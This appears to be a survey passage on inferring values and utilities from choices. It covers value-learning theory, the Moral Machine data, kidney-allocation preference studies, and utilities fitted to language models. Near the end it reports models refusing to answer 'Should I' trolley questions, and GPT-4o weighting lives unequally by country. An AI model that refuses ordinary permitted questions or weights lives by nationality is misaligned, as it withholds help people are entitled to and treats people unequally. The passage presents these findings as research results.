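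*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) uses Jeffrey and Bolker's framework to treat learning about values as describing one's options more finely. In its example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange, and each thinks that sharing it would be no better than fighting over it. On reflection, the arborist realizes that the seeds are what matter, and the baker realizes that the rind is. "We share the orange" now divides into two propositions, one in which the arborist gets the fruit and the baker gets the rind, and one in which they get the reverse. Suppose the first is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth −4. If they thought these equally likely, sharing was worth 0 to each before they reflected, and it is worth 4 to each once they can choose how to share.

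Like Armstrong, they require that the agent cannot expect its evaluations to move in a particular direction. With this requirement, they prove that refining one's values before acting has positive expected utility under quite general conditions. The agent benefits because it can choose the better version of an option, whereas the agent with the lenient reviewer benefited by changing the standard. They also note that the classic theorems on the value of free information about facts require states to be independent of acts. That condition fails when an evidential agent's choice of reviewer is a sign of its makers' standards.

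## Moral Machine and kidney allocation: inferring utility from choices

People's choices reveal what they value only to an observer who knows how they turn beliefs and values into actions. Suppose a woman in Newcomb's problem takes only the opaque box, and believes the predictor is right about 90% of the people who take one box and 90% of the people who take both. An observer who assumes she follows EDT can explain her choice by supposing that she likes money. If the observer instead assumes she follows CDT with the same beliefs, he must conclude that the extra $1,000 is worth nothing to her, or less than nothing, because under CDT taking both boxes is better by whatever that $1,000 is worth to her.

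Someone who takes both boxes is just as easy to misread. Let m be the value of the million and t the value of the extra $1,000, which is the same whether or not she also gets the million. Under EDT, one box is worth 0.9m and both boxes are worth 0.1m + t, so she should take both only if t is at least 0.8m. An observer who wrongly assumes she follows EDT will conclude that $1,000 matters to her at least four fifths as much as $1,000,000. If she follows CDT, her choice implies only that t isn't negative.

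Observing more of the one-boxer's choices helps. If she stops to pick up a $100 bill in the street, it becomes hard to believe that she has no use for $1,000. But this inference assumes that she values money the same way in both situations. The observer also needs to know her beliefs, and under Bolker's axioms even a complete preference ranking generally does not determine them.

### Telling values from mistakes

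People also make mistakes, so an observer has to decide which of their choices reflect what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone is not enough to decide this. They model a person as a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which contains all of the person's biases and errors. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. They assume the observer knows the person's policy π perfectly and looks for a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

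Every reward function passes this test, because for any R we can choose a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. So unless we assume something about the planner, we can't rule out any account of what a person wants, even if we know exactly what they will do.

One might hope that the simplest explanation is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann show why it need not be. Each of these explanations fits everything the one-boxer will ever do:

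- She values nothing, and her planner produces her actual behavior regardless.
- She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else.
- She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else.

They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. A program that describes the simplest fitting pair, p and R, needs only a short addition to compute π by applying p to R, and another to turn π into any of the three explanations above, so these explanations are almost as simple as the simplest one possible. If p and R fit, so do −R and a planner that flips the sign of its input before doing what p does, and describing this reversed pair also takes only a short addition.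 The observer therefore cannot use simplicity to determine whether the one-boxer is pursuing money or trying to avoid it.

The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the useless ones. They point out that it would have to quantify every bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When psychologists argued with participants about Allais's puzzle, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational.

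Yet people often agree about what others want and where others have gone wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about values and rationality that they did not learn from observation alone. Asking people what they want still requires such assumptions, because answers are also behavior, and the observer has to assume that the answers are honest and well informed.

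A common assumption, called noisy rationality, is that people choose better options more often but sometimes slip. This works well if the slips are random, but if someone makes the same mistake every day, the observer will take it for a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in a compromise where a learned planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to a person's systematic errors. Most studies that fit utilities to moral choices use noisy rationality without this adjustment.

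### Forty million decisions about a car

The largest collection of such choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. It will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Each group has one to five characters, drawn from 20 types that include children, doctors, athletes, criminals and dogs. A session has 13 dilemmas, 12 of them drawn from a set of about 26 million.

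Awad and colleagues estimated the effect of each attribute as a difference in the probability of being spared, averaged over all the other attributes. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. The effect of age was 0.49, which corresponds to sparing the young about 74.5% of the time in a dilemma between young and elderly characters. Respondents also showed weaker preferences for sparing women over men, fit people over less fit people, and high-status people over low-status people.

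The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and its respondents had a weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence, and its respondents had a stronger preference for sparing the young and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. Respondents in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. In a subgroup of 492,921 people who gave personal details, age, education, gender, income, politics and religion made little difference to their choices.

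The respondents chose to visit the site, so they are not a representative sample of their countries. Awad and colleagues don't think that carmakers or governments must follow the majority. German guidelines from 2017 prohibit distinctions by age. The survey suggests that these guidelines would be unpopular after an accident that killed a child, but it cannot show that they are wrong.

We can't infer individuals' utility functions from an average effect alone. The figure of 74.5% could mean that about three quarters of respondents always spare the young while the rest always spare the elderly, or that every respondent spares the young about three times in four. To tell these apart, we have to model individuals.

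### A utility function for every respondent

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, did this for 1,303,778 visitors to the site, using 18,254,285 of their comparisons. They describe an outcome x by 23 numbers: a count for each type of character, the total number of characters, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. Each respondent has a weight for each number, and the utility of x is

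U(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₂₃x₂₃ + noise

The noise follows a normal distribution with variance 1/2, independently for each outcome. Writing β·x for the weighted sum, the probability that the respondent chooses x over z is

P(x over z) = Φ(β·x − β·z)

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If the weighted sums are equal, the probability is 0.5. A lead of 1 raises it to 0.84 and a lead of 2 to 0.98. The fitted weights are those that make the respondent's actual answers most probable.

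Noothigattu and colleagues then combine the respondents by averaging their weights into a single set, which again gives a utility function with normal noise. They prove that if a voting rule treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalizes an option for rising in someone's ranking, then applying it to this averaged model will make the option with the highest weighted sum a winner. The car can therefore maximize the average utility function without holding a vote, much as society would under Harsanyi's theorem.

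In 3,000 test cases, this shortcut chose the same winner as a standard voting rule applied to rankings sampled from the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure how closely averaging reproduces the result of the vote, not whether the individual models are accurate or the decisions are right.

The averaging also gives more influence to respondents who answer consistently, because the model uses the same amount of noise for everyone and can represent consistent answers only with large weights. Suppose two respondents have a weight of 1 in favor of sparing a child over an adult, and a third has a weight of −3. The first two each spare the child with probability 0.84 and the third almost never does, so a randomly chosen vote favors the child 56% of the time. But the average weight is −1/3, so the system spares the adult. The match rate of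 98.2% suggests that such reversals are rare in this data. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines the effects of this kind of averaging.

Each person also makes only about 14 comparisons, which is little data for estimating 23 weights. In simulations with only ten features, models found the right winner 84.3% of the time when fitted to 30 comparisons per person and 92.4% of the time when fitted to 100. One remedy is to use other respondents' data when fitting each person's model, and another is to model groups instead of individuals. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits 24 weights to the pooled answers of each of 137 countries.

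The formula leaves out much that might matter to a respondent. The fifth person saved adds as much as the first, and a child's life adds the same amount whether or not the child is crossing legally. The formula also has no term for what happened before the brakes failed, such as a manufacturer's neglect or a promise to protect passengers. Awad and colleagues mention that a visitor could follow the rule that the car should always go straight on. None of the 23 numbers represents whether the car swerves, so the model can account for this visitor's answers only through preferences about the victims.

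Visitors also cannot refuse to choose. Someone who thinks the car should pick at random, for the same reason that a doctor might toss a coin for a kidney, still has to click on one group. So does someone who thinks neither death is worse. The model will represent both as having preferences they would deny.

### Weights for kidney patients

Kidney allocation is a more practical use of the same method. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors, and an algorithm chooses the matches. Several sets of matches may help the same number of patients. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) uses lay people's judgments to break such ties.

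They first asked 100 people which attributes an allocation policy ought to consider, and kept the three most popular: age, health-related behavior and general health. With two levels for each, there are eight kinds of patient. Another 289 people then judged all 28 pairs, giving 8,092 answers. Freedman and colleagues fitted these with the Bradley-Terry model, in which each kind of patient i has a score pᵢ and

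P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Four of the eight results were:

| Patient | How often chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 94.0% | 1 |
| Aged 30, rarely drank, skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| Aged 70, rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| Aged 70, drank heavily, skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

According to the model, people choose the patient in the top row over the patient in the second row with probability 1/1.236, or about 0.81. The first patient's score is more than four times the second's, but this doesn't mean that saving the first patient is more than four times as important. People might choose a slightly better option almost every time because it is obviously better. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this confusion of probability with value the main limitation of the method.

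Freedman and colleagues knew about the problem and tested whether it mattered. They replaced the scores with evenly spaced weights in the same order, from 1 for the top patient to 0.993 for the bottom one. In principle this can change a decision. Suppose the algorithm can match either the highest- and lowest-ranked patients or the second- and third-ranked ones. The first pair has the higher total under the original scores (1.003 to 0.339), but the second has the higher total under the evenly spaced weights (1.997 to 1.993). In simulations of five years of daily matching, however, the algorithm matched almost the same proportions of each kind of patient with either set of weights.

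The order of the weights considerably affected who was matched, but their sizes seem not to have mattered. The algorithm matched about 61.7% of patients with or without the weights, but with them it matched the most favored patients nearly twice as often as the least favored. Nearly all of the difference was among patients and donors with hard-to-match blood types. The study therefore gives a usable ranking of patients, but little evidence about the sizes of the utility differences between them, which are needed to calculate expected utility.

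It also gives everyone's answers a single set of weights. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) addresses differences between people.

### The same question on ten days

Fitting one set of weights to a person assumes that the person would give similar answers next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, including six that appeared in every session with the patients and their features in varying positions. The results cover 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

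When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals gave the same answer at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs in the larger study, they gave their own more frequent answer only 86% to 88% of the time. In one of these pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had been waiting for 5 years and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain 20 years, had been waiting for 3 and had no dependents. People chose the first patient 53% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants answered every repeated pair the same way each time.

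People do not seem to have answered inconsistently out of carelessness. On the pair just described, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. Their answers were also less stable when the fitted model gave the two patients similar scores. Noisy utility predicts this, since a small difference between two weighted sums gives a probability close to 0.5.

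But someone like Sartre's student, with no settled preference between two options, might waver in the same way. The small improvement argument suggests that we could distinguish the two cases by giving one patient an extra year of life. If the choice is merely close, the person's answers should shift by an amount we can predict from the weight they give to a year in other comparisons. If they have no settled preference between the patients, the extra year may make hardly any difference.

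Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs. In the larger study, linear models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 82.7% of pairs on average, while models of two different people agreed on 77.7%. Some of the disagreement is due to limited data, since even models fitted to an imaginary participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly agreed on only 89.3%. Even so, the model fitted to a person depends noticeably on the day of the session. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) also models individual and group preferences about kidney allocation and examines how stable they are over time.

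### How people explain their choices

A model can predict a person's answers without resembling how the person decides. Boerstler and colleagues' best nonlinear models reached an average accuracy of about 90%. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about which patients should get a kidney and why, and found that people often described something quite different from adding up weights.

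Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or treated a feature in some other nonlinear way. The interviewers had mentioned that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, and some participants then counted waiting time only if it was in that range. A linear model gives the difference between one and three years of waiting the same importance as the difference between four and six, but these participants would ignore the first and might care a great deal about the second. Others cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many.

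The linear formula handles thresholds poorly, but a utility function can include them because it can have any shape. Keswani and colleagues think some of the participants' other reasons do not fit easily into expected utility. Some participants gave lower priority to patients who had ignored warnings about drinking or smoking because they held these patients responsible for their illness, and not only because they expected them to neglect a new kidney. Others thought it unfair to use the number of dependents at all, or would use it only to break a tie. One could consequentialize these reasons by including them in the outcome, but the data would then have to record whether the patient had been warned and which facts the committee used in its decision, as well as how much the patient drank.

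Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview, and six lacked confidence in some of their judgments. If someone is still working out a view while answering, a model fitted to the answers mixes their earlier and later views. Most participants were open to using AI in this area, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and under close human supervision.

### Utilities fitted to language models

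Language models can answer thousands of such questions without getting tired, and researchers have begun fitting utilities to their choices too. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 short descriptions of possible events, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of these, and gave each event x a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that

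P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three choices formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of N lives with the curve a × ln N + b, then calculated how many lives in one country were worth one life in another. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. These rates depend on the shape of the curve. If two countries have the same a, a difference of 2.3a between their values of b gives a rate of ten to one, because ln 10 is about 2.3. If their values of a differ, the rate changes with the number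 of lives.

Another difficulty is that the options were presented as observations about the world, followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" This is very close to asking for news value, so the answer may reflect what else a model treats as likely given the observation, and not only the value of the lives. An exchange rate between desirabilities may therefore differ from the exchange rate between lives with everything else held equal.

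Later studies test whether a single utility function describes such choices. *Incoherent Values?* (June 2026) starts from Mazeika and colleagues' events. It takes the property that makes an event better or worse and varies it in seven steps, which gives 146 graded series. This is a more demanding test than predicting choices among a fixed list of sentences, because a utility function that measures value should respond to the amount of whatever is valuable.

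Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, test whether models are consistent when they estimate in dollars what a person prefers, rather than what the models themselves prefer. Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay $12 for a mug and $5 for a pen. It should then estimate that the person would pay $7 to exchange the pen for the mug. If it estimates $10 instead, no utility function with a constant value for each dollar fits all three answers. Ford and colleagues conclude that one utility function cannot faithfully summarize the judgments they collected.

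A utility function that fits a model's choices may not govern the rest of its behavior. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) uses the word "preference" only descriptively and takes no position on whether models have subjective experience. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) measures each model's utility ranking and tests whether that ranking affects performance on an open-ended task. The task stays the same, but the consequence of success is either one the model ranks high or one it ranks low, and judges rate the work without knowing which applied. The study describes a gap between utility and behavior, in which measured preferences fail to act as incentives. Similarly, a person might rank holidays consistently but try no harder to win one they ranked high than one they ranked low. The ranking alone would not show whether they didn't want a holiday or were already trying as hard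 as they could.

Refusals also make it harder to infer values from answers to moral dilemmas. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, tested four models on two standard cases. In the trolley case, diverting a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a person into the trolley's path. An earlier study had found that GPT-4o seldom gave the utilitarian answer in the trolley case. Himmelreich found that this was because the question "Should I…?" had led the model to refuse to answer. When asked whether the act is morally permissible, all four models mostly gave the utilitarian answer. In the footbridge case, models trained to reason at length gave more utilitarian answers than the others, but even these models often refused or gave a different answer. A researcher who counted a refusal as a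 vote against diverting the trolley would infer the wrong values.

The choice of question matters in other ways too. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) distinguishes what models judge to be right, what they predict people would do, and what they decide themselves. A utility function fitted to one of these kinds of answer may not predict the others. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) examines whether models can find options that the dilemma does not offer. A forced choice between two outcomes cannot reveal this, whether a model or a person is choosing. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares models with people on kidney allocation and studies indecision as well as choice.

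### Where uncertainty enters

The probabilities in the formulas fitted to all these choices are probabilities that someone will pick an option, not the chooser's credences about what will follow. Awad and colleagues told Moral Machine visitors exactly who would die, so their answers only rank sure outcomes. The answers cannot show whether respondents would average over uncertain outcomes, or how they would compare a certain injury with a 10% chance of death.

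The kidney surveys include some uncertainty, because patients differ in how many years of life they can expect to gain, but participants see only the expected number. A patient who will certainly gain 10 years therefore looks the same as one with an even chance of gaining 20 or none. Two of Keswani and colleagues' participants pointed out that the years were not guaranteed, but no comparison tested how much this mattered to them.

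*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) presents models with 100 dilemmas, with and without a statement of the consequences. Overall, the models agreed with people's quick judgments in 62% to 88% of cases. Adding the statement changed the decision of one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, in 12 of 98 cases, so consequences evidently affect some decisions. Because the study neither states nor measures probabilities, it cannot test whether models weight consequences by their probability, as in an expected utility calculation.

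Mazeika and colleagues come closest to testing Jeffrey's equation. They asked models to compare ordinary events with lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100, and found that in larger models the fitted utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes. This result is substantial because the fitted scale comes from how consistently a model chooses, and utility gaps measured that way need not match gaps measured with lotteries.

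They then did the same with events whose probabilities the models had to judge for themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their probabilities given that a Democrat wins. Larger models came closer to this as well. This average is a conditional expectation of the kind EDT uses, except that it conditions on an event rather than an action.

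Another of their tests is closer to a choice between actions. It used 20 simple processes in which each of two starting states leads to a good or bad end state with some probability, so the value of a starting state should be the average value of its possible end states, weighted by their probabilities. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better, and the fit became poor when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. But a starting state both helps to cause its end state and is evidence of it, so CDT and EDT predict the same values.

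Choices can distinguish EDT from CDT only when the chooser's action is evidence of something it does not cause. Suppose a doctor must give a kidney either to Ann, who would gain ten years of life, or to Bob, who would gain nine. Yesterday, a predictor that is right 90% of the time sent a second kidney, worth ten years to another patient, only if it predicted that the doctor would choose Bob. Counting years of life, EDT values choosing Bob at 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 and choosing Ann at 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 11. Under CDT, choosing Ann is better by one year. A doctor who chooses Bob may be reasoning evidentially, or may think that Bob's nine years matter more than Ann's ten. An observer could test this by also asking the doctor to choose between Ann and Bob without the predictor. If the doctor chose Ann in that case, a preference for Bob could not explain the choice made with the predictor, provided that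 the doctor believed in the predictor and valued the patients' lives the same way in both cases.
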